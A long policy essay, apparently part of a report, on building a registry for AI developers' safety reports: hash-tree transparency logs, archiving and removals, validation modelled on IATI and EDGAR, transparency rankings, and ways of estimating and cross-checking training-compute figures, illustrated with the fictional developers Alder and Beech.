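In *IATI Data Removal Guidance*, a forum discussion, IATI's technical team told users that how long to keep data was a separate question from how to remove it, and that it might look at retention later. Leaving retention for later makes sense for aid, because publishers update their spending data regularly and most users want the latest figures. Anyone who wants a history can also save the ZIP file IATI offers of the whole collection. But a safety report records what a developer was prepared to state when it released a model, so the original has lasting value.

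### How a hash tree exposes tampering

Even if the registry keeps old versions, readers have to trust that its staff haven't altered a copy or quietly dropped an entry. A transparency log, a public record to which entries can only be added, lets outsiders check for such changes.

The best working example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to recognise secure websites. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other companies. Google engineers then designed a system of public logs and published the specification in 2013. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without these promises.

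A log arranges its entries in a hash tree. With eight entries, the process is:

1. The log computes a hash of each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Hashing h1 and h2 together gives h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
3. It does the same with those results, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes the last pair to get a single root hash. It then signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries, and publishes it.

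If someone alters one byte of entry 3, then h3, h34, h1234 and the root all change. The 32-byte root commits the log to every entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. If Alder's report is entry 3, the log gives the reader h4, h12 and h5678. The reader computes h3 from her own copy, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. If her result matches the signed root, her copy is the one in the log, and she has checked this without needing to see any other entry.

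Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. The proof takes three hashes for a log of eight entries, about ten for 1,000 entries, and about twenty for a million. At 32 bytes per hash, ten hashes take up 320 bytes and twenty take up 640.

A consistency proof shows that the operator hasn't removed or rewritten anything in the log since an earlier date. Suppose an outsider saved the root, the hash of h1234 and h56, when the log had six entries. The log now has eight entries, and the operator gives her h1234, h56 and h78. She hashes h1234 with h56 and checks that the result matches the root she saved. She then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and checks that hashing h1234 with h5678 gives the new root. If both results match, the longer log begins with the same six entries in the same order. An operator who had deleted entry 2 couldn't supply a value of h1234 that passed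 both checks.

These proofs only work if somebody asks for them. In Certificate Transparency, independent monitors regularly download the new entries, check each new root against the last one and search for domain names they care about. In September 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission.

Monitors also have to compare roots with one another, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs, one with the original report on Alder-3 to show Alder and one with an altered report for everybody else. Each log would pass consistency checks. Two monitors would discover the fraud as soon as they compared roots for the same number of entries and found that they differed.

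Each entry for an AI report could list the developer, the model's identifier, the report's web address and hash, and the date the registry received the report. Developers would watch for false entries in their names, and groups such as the Midas Project could watch for revisions.

A hash tree may be more than a small registry needs. Certificate Transparency covers billions of certificates, which few people could store, but the hashes of 1,000 reports take up only 32 kilobytes, so anyone could download the full list every day and compare it with the previous day's. A registry could begin by sending the full list to a few universities and libraries each night, and add a hash tree if the list became too long to compare directly.

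### What a log can't do

A log can prove that a file changed, but it doesn't keep the file, and nobody can reconstruct a 200-page report from a 32-byte hash. If Alder edited its report and nobody had saved the original, the log would contain two different hashes and their dates, but readers couldn't tell whether Alder had corrected a typo or deleted a test result.

The log can also let readers verify copies kept by other people. When a newsletter offers the original version of a system card, readers have to trust that it is genuine. If the log contained the original's hash, they could confirm this by computing the hash of the newsletter's copy and checking that the two match.

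A log also can't record a version that the harvester never downloaded. OpenAI's line about GPT-4.5 lasted only hours. If a version is online for six hours and the harvester visits once every 24 hours, the chance of catching that version is one in four. A harvester that visits hourly will catch it unless the visits fail. Thirty developers with ten reports each would require 7,200 visits a day, which one computer could easily handle. A developer could still replace a file between two visits, so the harvester should also download each report as soon as the developer registers its address.

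### Where to keep permanent copies

The registry is the natural place for a full archive because it already downloads every file. Storage would cost little. If each of 300 reports went through five versions of 20 megabytes each, the archive would take up 30 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The registry is more likely to run short of money for the staff who answer requests and maintain the system, and if it closed, its archive could be lost.

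National libraries last longer. Many have a legal right to copy websites from their own country, but they often visit a site only once or a few times a year, too rarely to catch most edits. In Britain, readers usually have to visit a library building to see pages collected under this right. The Library of Congress chooses which sites to collect and usually waits a year before opening its copies to the public.

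Anyone online can use the Internet Archive and ask it to save a page immediately. But it can't save everything. The obstacles it lists include pages that rely heavily on JavaScript, sites that block automated visitors, logins and paywalls. It also found that 18 per cent of Pew's 5.4 million addresses still worked but had no copy in the Wayback Machine.

| | Registry's own archive | National library | Internet Archive |
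|---|---|---|---|
| What it would hold | Every version that the harvester finds | Occasional copies of the sites it covers | Whatever its crawlers and the public save |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Sometimes only visitors to the building | Anyone |
| Main weakness | May not outlive its funding | Misses most edits | Coverage depends on chance and on the developer's site |

Any archive can fail. A cyberattack in October 2023 put much of the British Library's online service out of action for months, and another in October 2024 took the Internet Archive offline for several days. The registry should therefore keep the main archive, ask the Internet Archive to save each new version, and give a full copy to at least one library. Anyone could then compare the copies and, if they differed, use their hashes to tell which was right.

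A registry that holds the documents itself usually keeps earlier versions automatically. A company that wants to correct a document on EDGAR normally files an amendment, and the original stays available. If developers host their own files, a registry can offer readers the same thing only if it stores every version.

### Corrections and removals

Most new versions will be honest corrections, which Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) presents well. Its dataset pages list each superseded file with the date and reason for the update. The ONS also distinguishes planned revisions, which follow from new data or methods, from mistakes. A registry could do the same for Alder, listing the current report first and earlier ones below it, with a short reason for each change. If Alder gave no reason, the entry should record that, so that readers could at least see there had been an unexplained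 edit.

Sometimes the registry will have to take a file down. A report might contain an employee's private details, a trade secret that Alder forgot to black out, or test results detailed enough to help someone make a weapon. If the archive never allowed removals, this material would stay public. IATI lets anyone request a removal if they identify the data, explain their connection to it and give a reason. It can sometimes act without the publisher's consent.

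But the registry should keep the entry even when it removes the file. The *Remove Data Procedure* of CEDA, a British archive of environmental data, tells staff to keep a withdrawn dataset's catalogue record and change its status to "Removed". For Alder's report, the registry would keep the model's identifier, the dates and a general reason such as "personal data", so readers would know that a report had existed and been withdrawn. If the problem was one paragraph, the registry could publish a copy with that paragraph blacked out.

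The hash would also stay in the log, because nobody can remove it without breaking the consistency proofs. This is harmless for a long PDF, since nobody could guess every byte, but riskier for a small data file. Suppose Alder withdraws a file because it published its compute figure by mistake, and readers know everything else in the file. If the figure is between 1.0 and 99.9×10^26 and given to one decimal place, it has only 990 possible values. A laptop could try them all in under a second and find the one that gives the logged hash.

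The registry can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before computing the hash for the log. It would publish the number with the file so that readers could check the hash, and delete both if it had to withdraw the file. Anyone who had saved both could still prove that their copy was genuine. Without the number, other people couldn't use the hash to test guesses about what the file contained.

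## Checking automatically whether a report is complete and well formed

Storing every version of Alder's report does not ensure that any of them includes everything the law requires. A person can check each report against a list of the requirements, and a validator can do the mechanical part of that check as soon as the file arrives.

### From an unreadable file to a wrong total

IATI's files are in XML, a text format that puts a label at the start and end of each piece of data. A validator for such files checks four things.

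1. Can a program read the file? If a label opens and never closes, or the address returns an error page, the check stops here.
2. Does the file follow the schema? The schema is the formal list of fields, and it sets out which ones are compulsory and what type of value each takes. "Spring" in a date field fails.
3. Do the coded values exist? Standards use codes where everyone has to mean the same thing, such as the sector a project belongs to. The checker for the 360Giving standard, which covers charitable grants, lists every value that isn't on the official list, according to 360Giving's *Check data quality*.
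4. Do the fields agree with one another? A project's end date has to come after its start date, and if a publisher splits the project between countries, the percentages have to add up to 100.

The order is practical, because a program can't add up percentages in a file it can't read.

IATI's Validator then grades each problem it finds (IATI, 2026). A breach of the schema is Critical. Breaking a rule that uses the word "must" is an Error, and breaking one that uses "should" is a Warning. The Validator also gives advice on making data more useful, which doesn't count against the publisher. A file takes the grade of its worst problem. The Validator doesn't check requirements that call for judgement, such as whether a description describes anything, or the extra rules that some donors set for the organisations they fund.

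IATI's searchable Datastore excludes only data that the Validator grades Critical. The Validator used to fail a whole file if one activity in it was critically invalid, so a single mistyped date could keep out 200 activities. It now assesses each activity individually, so the other 199 would pass. Data with Errors or Warnings go into the Datastore uncorrected. Some users are stricter. Akvo's *Checking your IATI data* explains that the Dutch foreign ministry's dashboard for organisations that must report to it loads data only if they validate.

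### How many files fail

On 30 April 2026, IATI's *Validation Against the Schema* listed 901 files from 149 organisations that broke the schema, about 7 per cent of the roughly 13,000 files in the system. Two entries for the World Bank accounted for 595 of the invalid files. Six weeks later Code for IATI, which runs a separate tracker, counted 374 invalid files from 146 publishers, and only four of those files were the World Bank's. The share of files that are invalid therefore depends heavily on how many invalid files one large publisher has that month, while the share of organisations with invalid files is steadier, at around one in twelve on both lists.

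The rate was probably higher in the past. Publish What You Fund's *Figuring out Fixes for the IATI Dashboard and Publishing Errors* reports 725 schema errors across 6,590 files, which is 11 per cent of files if each error was in a different file. The count is undated but comes from when IATI had 847 publishers. All these figures leave out problems classed as Errors or Warnings, so they understate how much of the data has problems.

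Publish What You Fund built an email alert service because many publishers don't know that their files are broken. *New Tool Checks Availability and Compliance of IATI Data* (2019) announced the service when 34 of 981 publishers had broken datasets. Sometimes the publisher has closed, so there is nobody to alert. Both of the 2026 lists include a file from an organisation listed as "Progressio (closed)".

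### Turning files away or flagging them

EDGAR checks the form of a filing before accepting it. If the filing fails, EDGAR suspends it, the public never sees it, and the company has to correct it and file again. IATI lets anyone register a file, even if it has errors, and publishes a report on them.

A gate gives companies a strong reason to fix mistakes quickly, since a suspended filing doesn't count as filed and the deadline still applies. It also ensures that everything in the collection meets a minimum standard of form. But companies comply largely because securities law obliges them to file, and a charity that publishes aid data voluntarily might give up if the system rejected its file. If IATI had turned away every file with a schema error last April, it would have lost almost 600 from the World Bank alone. Flagging errors keeps those files available to anyone willing to repair them,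 but some stay broken for years.

Neither method does much to improve a report's quality beyond making it complete and well formed. For example, the false bid for Avon was formatted well enough for EDGAR to accept it.

For AI safety reports, flagging a fault is clearly better than rejecting the report over it. People can still read a 200-page PDF when the release date in the registry has a typo. Rejecting the report would hide it and give Alder an excuse for having no entry. The registry should be strict only about numbers, leaving any compute figure that fails a check out of its totals until the developer corrects it. It should also email both of the developer's administrators about each fault and show how long the fault has been there, so that someone notices and fixes it.

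### Attempts to structure model documentation

A validator needs defined fields to check, but safety reports are mostly prose. The model card was much closer to a form when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short document with standard sections on intended use, test data, results and ethical considerations. Developers of the largest models still use the name, but their cards have grown, some to hundreds of pages, and don't share a common set of headings.

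Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, has had more success with structure. A card there can begin with machine-readable fields for the licence, languages, training datasets and base model, which the site uses in its search. Developers fill in the rest of the card unevenly. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards on the site and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often, though these are the sections a safety registry most needs.

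Two formats for listing the components of software, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024. They help a company that wants to know which models are in a product it has bought, but they are less useful for safety. SPDX has a field for a safety risk assessment, but it accepts only the values "serious", "high", "medium" and "low". None of the leading developers of closed models appears to publish its safety reports in either format.

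The EU's code of practice includes a documentation form with set fields, including one for training compute. Its fields are probably the best existing list for a registry to copy, although the completed forms aren't public.

Nobody has yet turned a long safety report into structured data, and it may not be worth trying. It's easier to leave the report as it is and attach a short record.

### A minimal record for Alder-3

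The record below covers what New York and California require of a large developer, plus compute, which neither state makes developers publish. For long discussions in the report, the record gives only page numbers. In this example, Alder releases the model on 2 March 2027.

| Field | Alder's entry | A program can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | D017; D017-003 | Both codes exist and belong together | Whether this is a new model or a new version |
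| Report | Web address and content hash | The link works and the file matches the hash | Whether the file is the full report |
| Contact | Email address | A test message doesn't bounce | Whether anyone answers |
| Dates | Report 1 March 2027; release 2 March 2027 | The report is no later than the release | Whether customers already had the model |
| Languages and outputs | English, Spanish; text | The codes are on the official lists | How well the model handles them |
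| Intended uses and restrictions | Pages 4–6 | The pages exist | Whether they are specific enough to be useful |
| Framework | Version 2, 10 January 2027 | The registry holds that version, and it was current on the report's date | Whether Alder followed it |
| Catastrophic risk assessment | Pages 31–88 | The pages exist | The quality of the assessment |
| Outside evaluators | One, named; pages 89–94 | The entry isn't blank and the pages exist | How independent they were and what access they had |
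| Redactions | Two; reasons on page 7 | A reason accompanies them | Whether the reason is good |
| Compute, in 10^26 operations | Base 0; added 3.0; total 3.0 | The parts add up to the total, which is above 1.0 | Whether the figure is right |

IATI's grades carry over fairly well to AI disclosures. A record that the program can't read, or one without a working link to the report, would be Critical. A missing contact would be an Error because the law requires one. A redaction without a reason would be a Warning, since the RAISE Act requires a justification only as far as secrecy and security allow. A report that leaves out compute would receive only advice.

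Some rules apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue doesn't have to summarise its risk assessments, so a validator that required a summary from every developer would wrongly mark the start-up's report as incomplete. The registry therefore has to record whether each developer is large, and check again every year, because the Act's revenue test is based on the previous calendar year.

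Consistency checks on the compute row can catch a typing error, but not a false figure that matches the other entries. Suppose Alder types 3.0×10^25 by mistake. The program would flag the figure because it is below the threshold for a frontier model and because the entry for Alder-3 Pro gives 3.0×10^26 for the same training run. But if Alder understated the original run's compute by a tenth and adjusted every entry to match, all the checks would pass.

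A language model could read the prose and flag, for example, that pages 89–94 seem to describe only tests Alder plans to commission. This would help the registry's staff decide what to read first. The model shouldn't decide the grade, because a developer would then have a reason to write its report for the software, and the registry would have trouble explaining a mistake.

The record would take perhaps an hour to fill in, and most of that time would go to finding page numbers. A web form could create the file, so nobody at Alder would have to learn a data format. The two officers who sign the report could sign the record along with it.

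### Scores from outsiders

A validator's report puts little pressure on publishers. Publish What You Fund's *Salvaging the 50m global aid dataset* calls the Validator and Dashboard "passive feedback tools" because they work only if publishers choose to act on them. Publish What You Fund's alternative is the Aid Transparency Index, a ranking that has appeared every two years since 2012.

The Aid Transparency Index scores each agency out of 100 on 35 indicators, which range from its annual report to the results of individual projects. According to the *2026 Aid Transparency Index Technical Paper*, software first tests the data each agency has published through IATI. Researchers then check some of the documents by hand and search the agency's website for whatever is missing. The agency sees its provisional score and has a few months to improve its data before the final round. Outside volunteer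 experts also review the findings. According to the *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process*, the researchers survey all agencies at the same time and score them against the same criteria.

The ranking nearly ended for lack of a fairly small amount of money. Its publisher warned in *Aid Transparency Index 2022* (2022) that it might have to close the index. Forster and Tilley (2025), in *Global aid dataset at risk with cancellation of 2026 Aid Transparency Index*, announced that there would be no 2026 edition because the publisher couldn't raise $300,000. The publisher's chief executive noted in Devex's *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here’s what it means* that the fifty agencies in the index accounted for 92 per cent of all spending in IATI.

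The Aid Transparency Index came back as a service that the agencies pay for. The *Aid Transparency Index 2026 Accreditation Process* sets the fee at £17,000 a year for two years, and agencies that score at least "fair" receive a seal to display. An organisation that pays for its own assessment might expect a lenient one, so Publish What You Fund keeps its assessors out of discussions about money, uses the same terms for everyone and doesn't sell help with fixing the data. The bigger weakness is that first-time participants can choose to stay unranked after seeing their results. A registry for AI developers shouldn't copy that, because the worst reports would be the most likely to go unranked.

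The new edition, published on 4 November 2026, ranks 33 organisations, down from 50. Paying doesn't seem to have earned the largest donors good marks. *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (Forster, 2026) reports that scores fell from 82.9 to 69.0 for Britain's foreign ministry, from 75.2 to 59.7 for Germany's aid agencies and from 48.6 to 42.6 for the US State Department. Spain's agency gained 57.7 points, the largest rise in the index's history.

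It is unclear how much of this movement the index itself causes. Forster and Tilley, who were trying to raise money for the index at the time, claim that data get worse between editions and recover only when an assessment begins. But the average for organisations in both of the last two editions hardly changed, from 62.7 to 62.1, according to allAfrica's *Le portefeuille souverain de la Banque africaine de développement, champion mondial* (2026). This isn't a fair test of what happens without the index, because the index returned early enough for organisations to tidy up their data, and the average leaves out any that stayed away.

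The timing of changes in the number of invalid files suggests that feedback prompted repairs, but this is well short of proof. Agencies were due to get their provisional scores in March 2026 and to work on improvements in April and May. Between the end of April and mid-June, the World Bank's invalid files fell from 595 to four and the African Development Bank's from 55 to three. But the Inter-American Development Bank had no invalid files on the April list and 25 on the June one. These three banks took the top three places. The two trackers may also treat some files differently.

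The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a comparable ranking for AI, run since 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They draw up 100 indicators of what a developer should disclose, choose the companies, collect what each has disclosed about its main model and how it is used, and score every indicator. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Training compute was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

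The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The researchers made several indicators harder, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four companies scored for the first time, including the two in last place. Meta's 29-point drop is harder to explain by these changes.

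The ranking seemed to work at first. The eight developers ranked in both of the first two editions all improved, by an average of 19 points, although OpenAI gained only one point. The reversal a year later suggests that a low score doesn't worry a company with plenty of customers. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. California's and New York's laws will probably have more effect than a ranking on the items they cover, which don't include compute.

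### Box-ticking

Fixed fields can encourage developers to fill in the form without thinking. Alder could enter "pages 31–88" for its risk assessment and pass every check even if those 58 pages were padding. Rankings can make this worse by rewarding format. On many of the Aid Transparency Index's indicators, an agency gets about 17 points out of 100 for information in a PDF and up to 100 for the same information in IATI's format. An agency short of staff might reasonably spend its time converting files instead of writing a better strategy.

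For 12 of the indicators, Publish What You Fund's researchers pick 12 documents or entries at random and read them to check that they are what they are labelled as. If fewer than six pass, the agency loses all its IATI points for that indicator. The organisation admits that this test is rough. An agency would pass about 61 per cent of the time if half of its documents were adequate, and about one time in eight if 30 per cent were.

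With thirty developers and about ten reports each, an AI registry's staff could look at the risk assessment in every report instead of a sample, and note any that were empty or irrelevant. This would catch padding, but it wouldn't show whether a serious-looking assessment was right.

Fixed fields also make omissions much easier to see. Because the aid index checks for the same items at every agency, Forster could show that the three largest donors' gaps were concentrated in their plans, such as future budgets and country strategies, while their past spending was mostly visible. A long, fluent safety report can hide a gap like that. If Alder had to leave the line for outside evaluators blank, readers would notice at once, and they could see which other developers had left it blank too.

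Box-ticking is therefore a better argument against scoring the record than against keeping it. If the registry awards no points, Alder gains little by padding a field, and readers can follow a link to the full report. People who want scores can calculate their own from the registry's data. They can also change the questions when companies learn to game them, as the Stanford researchers did in 2025, although that made it harder to compare the results cleanly with earlier years. The registry's fields should change only when the law does, so that readers can compare Alder's 2027 record with its 2030 one.

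## Checking training compute figures

A validator can't tell whether training Alder-3 took the 3.0×10^26 operations in Alder's record, and Alder can't just look the number up either. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) stress in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that the available methods give only an approximation. Anyone who checks the figure has to find out how Alder estimated it and what the estimate included before asking whether Alder was honest.

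### Two ways to calculate the figure

One method starts from the model's design and its training data. For each token, or chunk of text, a language model does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and training takes about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the model. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If Alder-3 has a trillion parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10^12 × (5×10^13), or 3×10^26 operations.

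The formula uses the number of parameters active for each token. Many large models divide their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups at a time. If Alder-3 had four trillion parameters but used one trillion for each token, entering the larger number would give four times the right answer.

The formula also ignores some computation that grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's estimate with a detailed calculation. The formula gave 3.8×10^25, about 6 per cent below the detailed figure of 4.06×10^25. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts, so the gap could be wider for a model trained mostly on long documents.

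The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or one another. Suppose Alder used 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 99 days at 35 per cent utilisation.

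1. Together the chips have a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second.
2. At 35 per cent utilisation, they do 3.5×10^19 operations a second.
3. There are 8,553,600 seconds in 99 days.
4. Multiplying the last two numbers gives 2.99×10^26, or about 3×10^26 operations.

Alder can easily count its chips and days, so most of the uncertainty is in the utilisation. At 30 per cent, the same run comes to about 2.6×10^26 operations, and at 40 per cent to about 3.4×10^26. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that tracks AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent, which would put Alder-3 between 1.7×10^26 and 5.1×10^26. Alder's own engineers should know the utilisation far more precisely, because idle chips cost the company a lot of money.

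Using the wrong peak speed can also cause mistakes. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and manufacturers publish a peak speed for each. If Alder trained in 16-bit and someone used the 8-bit speed with the same 35 per cent, the result would double to 6×10^26.

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But it can't distinguish between different kinds of work done on the same chips, which matters when the rules count only some kinds.

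### What two honest developers might count differently

The EU's official rules for counting compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gives a shorter set of principles in its *Issue Brief*. The two documents agree on several points, but the brief does not cover some of the hardest ones.

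**Failed runs.** Developers often try several versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Forum leaves out discarded versions because they aren't part of the final model. The Commission leaves out experiments that contribute to the model only through what people learn from them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead recommends counting all the compute a project used. The narrower count is a better guide to what one model can do, but the wider count better reflects how much compute the developer can afford.

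**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text if the text is private, including any text the developer discarded. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If both models are the same size, and generating a token takes two operations per parameter while training on it takes six, then generating 100 equally long samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the 260 units.

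In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The compute used to update the model clearly counts toward the training total. The Commission's annex doesn't name the attempts, but its general rule suggests that they count too. It expressly excludes the training of separate scoring models. The Forum's brief mentions neither. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reported that compute for reinforcement learning had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed compute for the rest of training.

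In **distillation**, a small model learns by imitating a larger one, called the teacher. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute towards the small model's total. Epoch's article with the DeepMind writers gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. If Alder used Alder-3 to teach a small model that took 0.2×10^26 operations to train, that figure would be a poor guide to the small model's abilities. The registry could address this by recording the teacher's identifier, much as it records a base model's.

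**Number precision.** The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, whatever number format it uses. Erben and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which a model uses 1-bit numbers. Their adjustment, based on energy use, could reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. Applying that to Alder-3 would cut its figure from 3×10^26 to 8×10^24, below even the EU's threshold.

**Combined models.** Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one larger model. Under the Commission's rule, their compute adds up to 10^26. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25, though they concede that a developer could use their method to hide compute.

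These choices could decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose Beech, the other fictional developer, trains a model called Beech-1. The table shows the work in units of 10^26 operations. The middle column assumes that Beech leaves out whatever the Forum's brief doesn't mention.

| Part of the work | EU guidelines | Forum's brief, read narrowly | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
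| Reinforcement learning: updates | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 0.10 | Left out | 0.10 |
| Private synthetic data | 0.15 | Left out | 0.15 |
| An abandoned run | Left out | Left out | 0.20 |
| Training a model to score attempts | Left out | Left out | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

New York's threshold is 1.0 in these units, so Beech-1 would be a frontier model under two of the counts but not the third. Beech could also reduce the EU count to 0.95, without changing the model, by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text.

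A registry can ask developers to file each part of the total separately, even though it can't settle which counting rule is best. Regulators could then work out the total under any rule, and old figures would still be useful if the rules changed. Anyone who publishes a total should state which rule they used.

The Forum also suggests that developers report only the best variant of each base model within a period such as six months. That would save work on safety assessments, but a registry needs all the variants to add up compute correctly.

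### A figure close to the threshold

Even under a single counting rule, the estimate has a margin of error. The European Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Developers also have to document their assumptions. The margin is wide partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training finishes.

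For Beech-1, an estimate of 1.1×10^26 with a margin of 30 per cent gives a range from 0.77×10^26 to 1.43×10^26, which includes New York's threshold. If every value in that range were equally likely, the model would have about a 65 per cent chance of being above the threshold. The state could point to the central estimate, while Beech could argue that nobody had shown the model to be a frontier model.

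If New York allowed the same margin, a developer could report a figure below the threshold for a model that was above it, without breaking the rule. If the true figure were 1.1×10^26, a report of 0.85×10^26 would be acceptable, because 30 per cent above it is slightly more than 1.1×10^26. Even a model that took almost 1.3×10^26 operations could be reported as just under the threshold. A developer that deliberately picked the lowest acceptable number wouldn't be using its best judgement, but that would be hard to prove.

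The problem is much smaller for a model like Alder-3, whose range would be 2.1 to 3.9×10^26, far above the threshold. The number of close cases also depends on who is estimating. The EU uses a much lower level, 10^23 operations, to help decide which models are general-purpose. The Stack reports that Epoch had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, so outsiders were unsure about more than a third of the candidates.

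The margin should shrink after training. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. With a 5 per cent margin, Beech-1's range would be 1.05 to 1.16×10^26, and Beech would have to dispute the counting rule rather than the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators when they commit chips to a run, when training finishes and when the model is final. A registry could use the same stages and label the first figure as a forecast.

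Lawmakers could also treat a model as covered whenever the top of its estimated compute range is above the threshold. A developer with a borderline model would then have a reason to measure its compute more carefully, whereas a wide margin of error now benefits the developer.

### What developers publish and what outsiders estimate

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that developers disclose little about training compute, so a registry would often have no published figure to check. According to Erben and colleagues, developers that do give a figure often don't explain their method. Meta was unusually open about Llama 3.1 405B, for which it reported using 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

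Epoch fills many of the gaps with its own estimates. If a developer publishes a compute figure, Epoch uses it. Otherwise, Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design and data. If it doesn't know enough about those, it estimates compute from the hardware used, as it did for ImageGPT, a 2020 image model. The developer reported using about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 1.25×10^14 operations a second. Epoch multiplied these two figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, and got 8.1×10^21 operations.

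When developers reveal almost nothing, Epoch can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. This works best for models that are about equally efficient to train. The estimate can easily be too high for a distilled model, because a small model trained well on a stronger model's outputs can score like a much larger one.

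Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence grades, and expects the true value to be in the stated range 90 per cent of the time. If Epoch estimated 3×10^26 for Alder-3, the grades would mean:

- "Confident", within a factor of 3: from 1×10^26 to 9×10^26.
- "Likely", within a factor of 10: from 3×10^25 to 3×10^27.
- "Speculative", within a factor of about 31: from roughly 1×10^25 to 9×10^27.

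The grade reflects the least certain of several facts about a model, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade suggests. Even so, only the top grade would give much assurance that Alder-3 is at or above New York's threshold.

Training compute is just as hard to determine for real models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5×10^26 operations, but it labels the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 0.5 to 2×10^26. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch estimated a range of 0.11 to 1.0×10^26, about a ninefold difference, from comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

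The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In Epoch's data, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so its rank may reflect developers no longer disclosing their compute as much as a lack of larger training runs.

Epoch's totals also leave out synthetic data generation, so they aren't directly comparable with figures under the EU's rules. A registry could show Epoch's totals, with their ranges, next to the developers' own figures. This could expose a tenfold error, but the totals are too rough to show that a developer left out a fifth of its compute.

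### Recalculating from what the developer files

The easiest check is for the registry to ask for the inputs to both formulas and redo the calculations. Alder would file its active parameters and tokens, and separately its chips, peak speed, days and utilisation. If it had entered the 8-bit speed by mistake, the hardware method would give 6×10^26 and the other method 3×10^26, and the registry's staff could ask why the results differ.

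This check already works on public data. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's database to compare the two methods on models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found similar results. Earlier research that had to guess some inputs found differences of up to a factor of two. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 16,384 chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B would need about 67 days to do its 3.8×10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for a modern frontier run.

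Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between the two results as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That threshold is far too generous for a developer that knows its own inputs. A registry should ask for an explanation whenever the results differ by more than about 30 per cent.

A developer that wanted to deceive the registry would make both sets of inputs agree. If Alder claimed 40 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, and 79 days instead of 99, both methods would give about 2.4×10^26. Recalculation therefore catches mistakes and careless lies, but the registry needs evidence from somebody other than Alder's management to catch a careful lie.

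Alder's staff are one possible source, since many engineers would know how long the run lasted. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and European law already protects people who report breaches of EU rules. Such a channel costs little to set up, but a registry can't count on anyone using it.

### Cloud records, chip purchases and electricity

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which need to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them. Alder's provider should have a record of 100,000 connected chips over 99 days, or 238 million chip-hours. Someone could combine that record with a plausible utilisation rate to test Alder's training compute figure without seeing the model.

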